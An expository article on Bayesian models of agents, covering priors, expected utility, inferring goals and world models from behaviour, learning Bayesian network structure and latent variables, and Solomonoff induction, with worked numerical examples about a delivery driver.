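# Bayesian models of an agent's goals: the choice of prior, variables and learning method

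## What a Bayesian agent is, and what the definition leaves open

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that holds a probability for each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the best expected result by its own standards. Economists and philosophers use the model mainly as a standard for rational choice. People who study artificial agents treat it as an ideal that a real machine could only approximate, because exact updating takes too much computing power (*Standard agent properties*, in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment).

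The agent begins with a hypothesis class, meaning the set of possible worlds to which it gives any probability at all, and a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives them before it sees any evidence. Each hypothesis h also fixes how probable a piece of evidence e would be if h were true. This number, P(e | h), is the likelihood. When e arrives, Bayes' rule yields the posterior, the agent's new probability for h:

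P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e) is the average of the likelihoods over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation in two steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. Evidence therefore never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities that both fit it.

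A posterior does not by itself settle what to do. For that the agent needs a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome, and it ranks each action a by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(h | e) × U(a, h), summed over all h

where U(a, h) is the utility of the outcome that a brings about if h is true. The utilities come from comparing gambles, by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Put the worst outcome at one end of a scale and the best at the other, then find the odds between those two at which the agent would just as soon have some outcome in the middle. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

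### A worked decision

Ana drives a delivery van. She can cross a mountain pass, which is either icy or clear, or take the slower valley road. A quick crossing on a clear road has utility 10, getting stuck on ice has utility 0, and the valley road has utility 4 either way. She is therefore indifferent between the valley road and a gamble with a 40% chance of a quick crossing and a 60% chance of getting stuck. At the depot she finds frost on the windscreen. Frost appears on 80% of mornings when the pass is icy and on 20% of mornings when it is clear.

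Ana's prior for ice is 0.2. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for ice and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a clear road, so after the frost she thinks the two equally likely. The pass is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and she takes it. Her colleague Ben has the same utilities and likelihoods, but his prior for ice is 0.5.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for ice | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Posterior for ice, after frost | 0.5 | 0.8 |
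| Expected utility of the pass | 5 | 2 |
| Expected utility of the valley | 4 | 4 |
| Choice | pass | valley |

Without the frost, both would have crossed the pass, since crossing was worth 8 to Ana and 5 to Ben. They both saw the frost and applied the same rule, but they made different choices. The choice changes at a prior of 3/11, or about 0.27.

### Behaviour and internals

Nothing so far requires Ana to do this arithmetic. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) starts with the way most people picture a Bayesian agent, as one that lists every possible history of the world, loops over the whole list at each observation, and averages utility over the list before each act. The usual definition requires only that an agent behave as if it did this. Wentworth and Lorell think people go on to imagine that the agent's internals work this way too, and wrongly conclude that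 the Bayesian model cannot fit a human.

Wentworth and Lorell's own agent works quite differently inside. Its world model is a diagram of causes and effects, built from small pieces that the agent reuses, much as a program calls the same function many times. The memory this takes grows in proportion to the size of the world, whereas a full list of possible worlds grows exponentially. An observation changes the nearby parts of the diagram, and its effect usually fades fast. For example, a bird flying past the office has no bearing on the price of petrol. Choosing takes little computation for a similar reason. Someone ordering lunch only needs to work out the difference in expected utility between the dishes, because almost everything else about their future cancels out. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the updating algorithm for large models is still an open problem. They also let the agent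 store intermediate results, which can become inconsistent with one another. When that happens, the agent is no longer strictly Bayesian even in its behaviour.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved the classic theorem on how much an onlooker can learn about such an agent from its behaviour alone. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, it maximises expected utility for exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique up to its scale. But this uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that, without this assumption, any other prior that gives every state some probability yields the same expected utilities, provided the utilities in each state are multiplied by the old probability divided by the new one.

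Suppose Ben gave outcomes on clear days four times as much weight as outcomes on icy days. He would then choose exactly as Ana does, both before and after the frost, while still believing that ice was two and a half times as likely as she first thought. A passenger who saw only their routes could not tell the two drivers apart. Baccelli notes that behaviour still determines desires much more precisely than beliefs, because the rescaling preserves the ranking of outcomes within each state and the ranking of the gaps between them.

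A recent result cuts the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and that succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices then reveal the true probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The trick is to set either-or goals. Pick an action and one of its possible results, and ask the agent either to open with move a and then see that result at most k times in a run of tries, or to open with move b and see it more than k times. A competent agent opens with the move that belongs to the likelier condition. Raise k until the opening move flips, and the flip gives an estimate of the probability. The error is at most

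√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability. For a fifty-fifty transition and a perfect agent, that is 0.1 at 51 sub-goals and 0.05 at 201. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the transitions with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour by such agents gives no information about the transition probabilities. They also assumed that agents never randomise and that they see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though for agents that randomise the proof holds only when δ is below one half.

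The theorem is consistent with Baccelli's point, because Richens and colleagues take the agent's goal as known and infer only its world model. If the utilities are also unknown, the ambiguity returns. Even when the goal is known, they recover a table of probabilities over states that they specified in advance. The proof cannot show how the agent stores that information or whether it uses it to plan.

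### Three open choices

The definition does not specify where the prior comes from. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, objects that the Bayesian framework "leaves open how to choose the model class" and the prior over it, and that the usual advice on both is informal. *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent that has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Some priors make the agent more confident that the next raven will be black, and others make it less confident, though all of them obey the rules of probability. Some Bayesians accept every such prior. Others require equal probability for each possibility, which would favour Ben's 0.5 when there are two possibilities. But if "icy" is split into "black ice" and "packed snow", the prior for a bad road becomes two thirds.

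The set of hypotheses matters as much as their weights. Neither driver gave any probability to a landslide, so no observation could make either of them suspect one. Researchers avoid this problem by assuming realizability, which means that the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this assumption and doubt that an agent smaller than its world can rely on it.

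The second choice is which variables the world model contains. Ana's model has a latent variable, ice, which she neither observes nor controls when she picks a road. She could drop it and just remember that half of her crossings on frosty mornings went badly, and her prediction and choice would be the same. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two agents who make the same predictions about a die, though one explains the rolls by an unknown bias and the other treats them as rolls with complicated correlations and no bias behind them. The variables can still matter later. If Ana hears that a lorry has gritted the pass, she can use a model that includes ice to see why frost is now less dangerous, which she couldn't work out from a record of frosty mornings alone.

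Designers face the same choice. *The Bayesian Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a Mars rover. Its builders know the planet's gravity and can design the machine around it, but the wind at the landing site has to be a variable that the rover measures. The definition does not require the latent variables to match anything real. Wentworth and Lorell imagine an agent that models itself as living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, while its inputs and outputs are wired to a light sensor and a motor in an office. It would predict badly and do nothing of interest, but it would still be a valid Bayesian agent. Savage's theory takes a set of states and a set of outcomes as given. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) constructs those sets from the language in which the agent describes its actions.

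Finally, the definition leaves open how anyone learns the goals. The example stipulated Ana's utilities, but suppose instead that she drives for a customer and does not know how much the customer minds a late parcel. The valley road is worth 4, as before, if the customer is impatient, and 8 if the customer is patient. If Ana gives the patient customer a probability r, the valley road is worth 4 + 4r to her, and after the frost she should switch to it once r passes a quarter. She might learn r from the ratings the customer leaves after each delivery, or from watching which road the customer takes when the customer drives. These two methods can go wrong in different ways. Averaging over two possible utility functions also assumes a common scale, which preferences alone do not supply. The threshold is a quarter only because both versions of the customer assign 10 to a quick crossing and 0 to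 getting stuck.

### Two problems called "learning goals"

In Ana's case, the agent itself is unsure what to aim for and has to learn what it, or the person it serves, values. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "value learning" for a hard version of this problem, in which a more intelligent successor has to learn the goals of the agent that built it, despite that agent's inconsistencies.

"Learning goals" can also mean that an observer infers the goal of an agent that already knows it. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, for example, an agent heads for a target square on a grid, and the observers, who do not know the target, see one snapshot of the agent on its way. Inferring a reward or utility function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning and with their own theorem. Planning derives behaviour from a world model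 and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their theorem derives the world model from behaviour and a goal.

An observer therefore has to start with some beliefs. A passenger whose van turns into the valley on a frosty morning can't tell from the turn alone whether the driver expects ice, like Ben, or has Ana's prior and a patient customer. The two problems overlap when Ana watches her customer drive, because she is then an observer trying to learn what she herself should aim for.

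### Two ways to build the world model

A graphical model is a probability distribution written as a graph of variables, such as frost, ice and arrival time, in which each variable depends directly only on its parents. Someone has to choose the variables in advance, and updating then changes their probabilities.

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, predicts a sequence by Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. The prior gives more weight to distributions with shorter programs (Arbital, *Solomonoff induction*). The definition doesn't specify any variables, so if anything corresponds to ice, for example, it is inside the programs that predict well.

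## Learning a world model by updating over graphical models

A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a closed circuit, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from ice to frost makes ice a parent of frost, and the table for frost gives its probability in each state of its parents. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

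P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Ana's model of the mountain pass already has an arrow from ice to frost. Suppose she adds an arrow from ice to a late arrival, because crossing an icy pass makes her late 90% of the time and crossing a clear one 10%. The probability of ice, frost and lateness together is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144.

This factorisation reduces how many numbers are needed to specify the model. A full table for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, but if no variable has more than k parents, the network needs at most n × 2ᵏ. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) builds a network for detecting credit-card fraud from five variables: fraud, the cardholder's age and sex, and recent purchases of petrol and jewellery. The only parent of petrol is fraud, while the parents of jewellery are fraud, age and sex. If all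 five were yes-or-no variables, the network would need 13 numbers and the full table 31.

The gap between the size of a full table and the size of a graphical model grows quickly with the number of variables. *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data* (Cooper and Herskovits, 1992) describes ALARM, a network of 37 variables and 46 arrows that models problems with anaesthesia during surgery. Its designer spent about 10 hours drawing the graph and 20 hours filling in its tables. A single table over all 37 variables would have needed more than 137 billion numbers.

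The order in which a modeller adds variables affects how many arrows the network has, and so how many probabilities the modeller must specify. In Heckerman's fraud example, starting with jewellery and ending with fraud joins every variable to every other. Heckerman advises drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, which people find easy and which nearly always produces a valid network.

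The saving comes from the missing arrows, each of which represents an independence. Ana's network has no arrow between frost and lateness. They are correlated because ice causes both, but once Ana knows whether the pass is icy, knowing about the frost doesn't help her predict whether she will be late. The same is true of a chain in which a cold night causes ice and ice causes lateness. The pattern reverses when two arrows point to the same variable. Suppose ice and landslides occur independently and either can close the pass. Knowing about the ice doesn't help Ana guess whether there has been a landslide until she hears that the pass is closed. After that, learning that there is no ice makes a landslide much more likely.

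### Updating by message passing

To update on the frost, Ana could list every combination of ice, frost and lateness, cross out those without frost, and add up the probabilities of the rest. ALARM has too many combinations to list. In 1986 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a scheme in which each variable exchanges messages only with its neighbours in the graph.

In Ana's case, the message from frost to ice is the pair of likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the prior by these and rescaling gives the probability of 0.5 that she reached at the depot. The message from ice to lateness carries this new probability, and the chance of being late over the pass rises from 0.26 to 0.5. Suppose the radio then reports a skidding lorry, and that such reports are three times as likely when the pass is icy. Multiplying in this second message the same way raises the probability of ice to 0.75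 and of lateness to 0.7.

Each message summarizes all the evidence on one side of an arrow. If the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows, one sweep of messages inward and one outward gives the exact posterior for every variable. With loops, the same evidence can reach a variable by two routes and be counted twice. The most common remedy is to group variables into clusters that form a tree and pass messages between the clusters. This works well until the clusters get too big. As Heckerman notes, exact updating in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and approximate updating is NP-hard too.

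### Learning the probabilities

So far Ana has had her tables ready-made. An agent that must learn them treats each unknown probability as another quantity to be uncertain about. The usual prior for the probability of a yes-or-no result is a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) acts as if the agent had already seen a cases of "yes" and b cases of "no", which is why people call a and b pseudo-counts. After h real cases of "yes" and t of "no", the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t), and the probability that the next case is a "yes" is

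(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

Beta(1, 1) makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If Ana starts with this prior and sees frost on four out of five icy mornings, she gives frost a probability of 5/7, or 0.71, on the next icy morning. For a variable with more than two values, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta distribution, with one pseudo-count per value.

Learning the tables is easy if the agent observes every variable in every case and its prior treats the rows of the tables as independent. The agent can then update each row separately, so what Ana sees on icy mornings doesn't affect her estimates for clear ones.

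A single Beta distribution cannot express every belief. Heckerman imagines tossing a drawing pin that may have come from a magic shop. The pin could be normal, or heavily weighted to land on either its point or its head. The right prior is a mixture of three Beta distributions, which amounts to adding a latent variable for the kind of pin.

### Learning the graph

An agent may also be unsure which variables depend on which. It then gives each graph G a prior and updates on the data D as usual:

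P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

The last term is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the graph gives to the data after averaging over all the numbers that could fill its tables. Cooper and Herskovits found an exact formula for it. They assumed discrete variables, independent cases, no missing values, and a uniform prior for each row of each table. If a variable has r possible values, a row with counts N₁, …, N_r adding up to N contributes the factor

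(r − 1)! × N₁! × … × N_r! / (N + r − 1)!

and the marginal likelihood is the product of these factors over every row of every table. For a yes-or-no variable with counts a and b, the factor is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!.

Take ten observations of two such variables, X and Y:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the graph with no arrow, X has no parents, so its table has one row, with counts of 5 and 5. Its factor is 5! 5! / 11! = 14,400 / 39,916,800 = 1/2772. Y has the same counts, so its factor is also 1/2772. The marginal likelihood is therefore (1/2772)² = 1/7,683,984.

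Adding an arrow from X to Y leaves the factor for X at 1/2772. Y now has one row for X = 0, with counts of 4 and 1, and another for X = 1, with counts of 1 and 4. Each row contributes 4! 1! / 6! = 24/720 = 1/30. The marginal likelihood is 1/2772 × 1/30 × 1/30, or 1/2,494,800.

Dividing the second result by the first gives 2772/900, so the data favour dependence by about 3.1 to 1. An agent that began with even odds would give dependence a probability of 0.755.

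X and Y agree eight times out of ten in the table. If each graph could use the probabilities that fit the data best, the ratio would be 6.9 to 1 in favour of the arrow. Averaging over all possible values of the probabilities reduces this ratio by more than half, because with an arrow, Y has two unknown probabilities instead of one, and most pairs of values for them fit the data badly. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises unnecessary arrows without a separate rule against them. Other pseudo-counts would change the averaged ratio.

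The agent can make predictions without choosing a single graph by weighting each graph's prediction by that graph's posterior probability. Given X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 5/7 under the graph with an arrow and 1/2 under the graph without one. The weighted average is 0.66.

Small samples can leave the posterior spread over many graphs. Cooper and Herskovits drew ten cases from a chain, x₁ → x₂ → x₃, and scored all 25 possible graphs on three variables, with equal priors. The most probable graph was the true chain with both arrows reversed, with a posterior probability of only 0.112. The true chain was second, at 0.109.

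### Graphs that observation cannot separate

Reversing the arrows in that chain changes none of its independences. In the simplest case, with only two variables, any distribution that fits an arrow from X to Y also fits an arrow from Y to X, because P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y) both equal the joint probability. Ana could draw her arrow from frost to ice, recalculate the tables, and predict exactly as well as before.

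*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a test for larger graphs. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures, which are places where two unjoined variables both have arrows into a third. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) proves that they also allow exactly the same set of probability distributions, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

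The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes:

| Arrows | Graphs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two, meeting head to head | 3 | 3 |
| Two, in a chain or a fork | 9 | 3 |
| Three | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 11 |

If a network represents only independences, graphs that imply the same independences should get the same score. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (1994), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, pointed out that the uniform priors of Cooper and Herskovits break this rule. The two arrow directions get the same score in the ten-observation example only because its counts are symmetrical. In a five-case example from Cooper and Herskovits, the posterior is 0.33 for an arrow one way, 0.40 for the other way, and 0.27 for no arrow.

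The pseudo-counts cause the problem. Using Beta(1, 1) in every row adds two imaginary cases for the first variable but four for the second, whose table has two rows. Heckerman and colleagues instead derive all the pseudo-counts from one imaginary sample. The user draws a network of their prior beliefs and says how many cases those beliefs are worth. If the imaginary sample has four cases, one for each combination of values, both directions of the arrow in the five-case example get a marginal likelihood of 1/1120. Heckerman and Geiger (1995), in *Learning Bayesian Networks: A Unification for Discrete and Gaussian Domains*, prove that equivalent graphs always get the same marginal likelihood under such a prior. Reversing arrows one at a time can turn a graph into any equivalent one, passing only through equivalent graphs, and none of these reversals changes the marginal likelihood.

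Heckerman and colleagues also use the expert's network to set the prior on graphs. They multiply a graph's weight by a constant no greater than one for every arrow on which it differs from the expert's network. They tested their method on ALARM with only 100 cases, using a deliberately corrupted version of the true network as the expert's opinion. Error was measured by cross-entropy, which is zero for a perfect match. At the best setting, an imaginary sample of 16, the learned networks had an error of 1.6, compared with 13.6 for a network with no arrows.

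The rule of equal scores need not hold for networks whose arrows stand for causes. "Ice causes frost" and "frost causes ice" are different hypotheses, and an agent can reasonably give them different priors. If the two have equal marginal likelihoods, observation alone will never change the ratio of their probabilities, but acting can. If Ana scrapes the frost off her windscreen and the pass stays just as icy, that is evidence against frost causing ice. Assumptions about the noise in the data can sometimes distinguish the hypotheses too, for example when effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) surveys methods of this kind.

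### Searching the space of graphs

For one to five labelled variables, the number of possible graphs is 1, 3, 25, 543 and 29,281. For ten variables it is about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, according to OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*. The counts follow a recurrence, which MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives as

aₙ = Σ (−1)ᵏ⁻¹ × C(n, k) × 2ᵏ⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾ × aₙ₋ₖ, summed over k from 1 to n, with a₀ = 1

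Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k variables out of n. Every graph without a closed circuit has at least one variable with no parents. Each term therefore counts the ways to pick k variables to have no parents, choose whether each of them points to each of the others, and arrange the others in a smaller graph without a closed circuit. The alternating signs correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables the sum is 3 × 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 × 1 + 1 = 25.

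Since nobody can score 10¹⁸ graphs, Cooper and Herskovits used a greedy search called K2. The user orders the variables, and a variable's parents can only come from those before it. K2 starts each variable with no parents, adds whichever parent raises the score most, and stops when no addition raises it. From 10,000 simulated cases, it rebuilt the ALARM network with one arrow missing and one extra, in under 17 minutes on a Macintosh II. It found the same graph from 3,000 cases, but from 100 cases it missed 5 arrows and added 33 false ones. The result on the larger samples is impressive, but Cooper and Herskovits took the order of the variables from the true network, which made the search much easier.

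K2 also returns a single graph, but a Bayesian agent needs the whole posterior. A popular alternative, structure MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo), moves randomly from graph to graph by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time. Its rules make each graph's share of the visits approach its posterior probability. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains that structure MCMC can get stuck when two probable graphs differ in many arrows, because the path between them runs through improbable ones. Order MCMC instead moves between orderings of the variables and, for each ordering, sums over the sets of parents it allows. This can explore much better, but it changes the prior over graphs. With three variables, the graph with no arrows fits all six orderings and a chain fits only one, so weighting the orderings equally gives the graph with no arrows more prior weight than the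 chain.

Newer methods approximate the posterior over graphs without a random walk. DiBS represents graphs as points in a continuous space and moves a set of these points until together they approximate the posterior, with a penalty for cycles. DAG-GFlowNet trains a neural network to build graphs step by step, so that it produces each graph with roughly its posterior probability. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) develops the theory behind DAG-GFlowNet.

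*Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) notes that a prior that gives every graph equal weight puts almost all of its total weight on graphs with many arrows, because there are so many more of them. The paper's alternative divides a graph's weight by the number of variables once for every arrow.

More data will eventually outweigh such a prior, but the speed depends on the true graph. In *Bayesian causal discovery*, Lungu, Shaska and colleagues (2025) study linear effects with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every variable, a setting where even the directions of the arrows can be recovered. They start with equal weight on every graph. If no arrow can be added to the true graph without creating a cycle, its posterior probability approaches one exponentially fast. Otherwise it approaches one no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so cutting the remaining doubt to a tenth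 can take a hundred times as much data. The data rule out an unnecessary arrow only slowly because an arrow with a strength close to zero is hard to distinguish from no arrow. In the ten-observation example, it would therefore take many more cases to establish real independence than real dependence.

Several papers deal with relationships that simple tables cannot capture. In *SVI-DAG* (2026), each variable depends on its parents through a neural network, and the method approximates a joint posterior over the graph and the networks' parameters. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) handles priors for which the marginal likelihood has no exact formula. It fits a bell curve around the best parameters, and applies this method to gene activity in breast cancer. *Causal Atlases from Entropic Inference* (2026) drops the prior on graphs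 and instead weights graphs by how well they score and by how large a region of similar graphs the data support. This avoids an arbitrary choice of prior, but what takes the prior's place now comes from the data, which departs from Bayes' rule.

### Adding latent variables

All these methods choose arrows between variables that someone has already named and measured. To add a latent variable, Cooper and Herskovits treat it as a variable whose value is missing in every case. They fill in the missing values in every possible way, score each completed data set with the usual formula, and add up the results. One yes-or-no latent variable can be filled in 1,024 ways for ten observations and about 10³⁰ ways for a hundred. Cooper and Herskovits admit that their method is too slow for most real problems.

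Practical methods approximate the sum. Gibbs sampling starts with arbitrary values for the missing entries and redraws them one at a time, each from its probability given everything else. The expectation–maximisation algorithm alternates between computing the expected counts under the current tables and re-estimating the tables from those counts. It finds good tables, though not always the best ones.

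An agent could propose any number of latent variables, each with any number of values. Cooper and Herskovits suggest capping the number of latent variables, or giving a nonzero prior to only a few graphs that contain them. Data on the observed variables may not determine which latents to include. In the ten-observation example, a latent common cause of X and Y could produce every distribution that an arrow from X to Y could, because the latent could copy X. Two agents with the same data may therefore settle on different latents.

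Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose that an agent should learn the graph, the parameters and the values of the latent variables together. They work in active inference, a theory of behaviour in which the agent has no separate utility function. Its world model describes how things should go as well as how they do go, and the agent acts to make the two match. To learn the model, the agent tries to maximise the marginal likelihood of its data d after averaging over all three unknowns:

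log P(d) = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy is the average log probability that the posterior's models assign to the data. Complexity measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The exact calculation requires far too much computation, so the agent uses an approximate posterior and maximises a lower bound on log P(d). The bound splits into separate parts for the graph, the parameters and the latent values, which lets the agent update each at a different rate. It updates the latent values after every observation, the parameters after a small batch, and the graph after a larger one, since learning a graph takes much more data.

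Much of the proposal concerns the prior. Giving every graph equal weight favours hypotheses that many graphs can represent. Two of the three graphs on two variables represent dependence, so in the ten-observation example, giving each graph a third of the prior raises the posterior for dependence from 0.755 to 0.86 with no new evidence. Da Costa and colleagues would assign prior probability to classes of equivalent models, and give similar models similar weights. But they have no suitable measure of similarity, because the usual ones give an infinite distance between models with different sets of variables.

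The learner would also start with knowledge that holds in any natural environment. For example, objects can't affect each other at a distance, but agents can. If two things seem to interact at a distance, the learner can conclude that at least one is an agent, without first having to discover this difference between agents and objects.

Another tool, Bayesian model reduction, lets the agent try a different prior after seeing the data without repeating the inference. The marginal likelihood is multiplied by the average of the new prior divided by the old prior, taken over the old posterior. If the prior for dependence in the ten-observation example had been 0.8 instead of 0.5, this factor would be 0.755 × 1.6 + 0.245 × 0.4, or about 1.31. Picking the prior with the highest marginal likelihood can overfit, so Da Costa and colleagues advise waiting until there is plenty of data.

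The paper proposes a research plan and contains no experiments. It cites AXIOM as evidence that the approach is practical. AXIOM uses models built around objects, and it mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps of play. This is encouraging, but arcade games have clear objects and fixed rules, so it falls well short of a test in the open world.

### Causal models written as programs

A network with a fixed list of variables cannot describe a world of unlimited size. Wentworth and Lorell therefore write their agent's causal model as a program that can call itself. Their example computes a factorial. Each call contains another call with a smaller number, so a few lines of code represent an infinite graph.

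Ana's model can work in the same way. Suppose ice tends to persist from one morning to the next:

```
morning(t):
    ice   = yes with probability 0.6 if morning(t − 1).ice, otherwise 0.1
    frost = yes with probability 0.8 if ice, otherwise 0.2
```

Each line still gives the probability of a variable given its parents, as in an ordinary network, but the graph now includes infinitely many past mornings. In the long run, there is ice on 20% of mornings, which matches Ana's original prior.

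When Ana sees frost today, the probability of ice today rises from 0.2 to 0.5, as before. A message then travels back along the chain, raising the probability of ice to 0.35 for yesterday and 0.275 for the day before. The increase halves with every further step. Ten mornings back, the increase is about 0.0003, so Ana can stop there and still have a very good approximation to updating the whole infinite graph, after visiting only about ten of its variables.

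This example is unusually easy because its graph is a chain whose shape never changes. In a general program, a random result can decide which piece of the model runs next, so the agent has to infer the graph's shape as well as its values. The agent may also use one piece in thousands of places, and if it is unsure how that piece works, evidence from any one place bears on all the others. The algorithm needed for large models is still missing, and Wentworth and Lorell expect it to resemble message passing.

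Working systems exist on a smaller scale. Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, built a prototype in which each hypothesis about causes is a short program. The prior is another program that generates these programs at random, and an experiment on the world corresponds to an edit of the code. General-purpose inference software then searches for the programs that best explain the data.

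Da Costa and colleagues discuss a more ambitious case, an agent that learned simplified Atari games by keeping beliefs over programs. It learned about as efficiently as human players. But it searched only programs up to a certain length, built from the same grammar as the games' code, so the true program was among its hypotheses from the start. That set was still extremely large, and Da Costa and colleagues doubt the method would scale to more complex environments, where the designer usually does not know what kind of process generates the data.

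## Learning a world model by Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction removes the restrictions on the Atari agent's programs and gives some prior weight to every program a computer can run. The agent receives a string of bits, such as the output of a camera, and predicts the next bit. Nobody tells it what the bits represent or which variables to look for.

### The prior

The definition starts with a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A laptop would qualify if it had unlimited memory. Toss a fair coin to choose each bit of a program, run the program, and look at the output. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A particular program p of length l(p) comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, so

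M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

No valid program may be the beginning of another. Without this rule, the weights would add up to more than 1. Arbital gives the example of the programs 0, 1 and 01, which would have a total weight of 1.25.

Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to strings with short programs. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) gives the example of a C program that prints 1 forever. It takes 28 characters, and a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. At eight bits a character, the endless 1s get more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the digits of π.

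The prior has a second form, which looks more like ordinary Bayesian updating:

M(x) ≈ Σ w(h) × P(x | h), summed over all hypotheses h, with w(h) = 2⁻ᴷ⁽ʰ⁾

Each hypothesis h is a probability distribution over sequences, and K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The two forms agree to within a constant factor. Some programs stop printing bits at some point and never resume, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. The hypothesis class therefore includes these defective distributions as well as all the computable ones.

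### Seven programs and three bits

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but suppose Ana has a toy machine with only seven. She uses it to predict frost, writing 1 for a frosty morning and 0 for any other. The program 110 copies the bits after it, so when those bits are random, its output is like a series of fair coin flips. There is frost on the first two mornings but not on the third.

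| Program | Output | Prior | After 1 | After 11 | After 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000000… | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 111111… | 1/4 | 1/2 | 8/11 | 0 |
| 100 | 010101… | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 101010… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | copies the bits that follow | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/11 | 1/5 |
| 1110 | 110110… | 1/16 | 1/8 | 2/11 | 4/5 |
| 1111 | 001001… | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Probability that the next bit is 1 | 1/2 | 11/16 | 17/22 | 9/10 |

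Most of the updating consists of ruling out programs, and after the third morning only two remain. The program that repeats 110 began with half the weight of the coin, but the coin gave the three observations a probability of only 1/8, so the repeating program now has four times the coin's weight. M(110) is 1/16 + 1/64 = 5/64 and M(1101) is 1/16 + 1/128 = 9/128, so the probability of frost on the fourth morning is (9/128)/(5/64) = 0.9. Few people would believe in a three-day cycle after three days, but Ana does because the toy machine has so few alternative programs.

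### How far the mixture can fall behind

A common way to score a predictor is log loss. After each bit, the predictor loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to that bit, so a prediction of 1/2 costs one bit and a prediction of 1/4 costs two. The total loss of the mixture on a string x is −log₂ M(x). Since M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them:

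M(x) ≥ w(h) × P(x | h)

This property is known as dominance. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x | h) + log₂(1/w(h))

The mixture's extra loss over h therefore never exceeds log₂(1/w(h)), which equals K(h) under the weights above. This holds for strings of any length, whether or not h is true. In Ana's example, the program that repeats 110 has predicted everything with certainty and lost nothing, while the mixture has lost log₂(64/5), or 3.68 bits. The program's weight is 1/16, so the limit is 4 bits, and the mixture will lose at most another 0.32 bits if the cycle continues forever.

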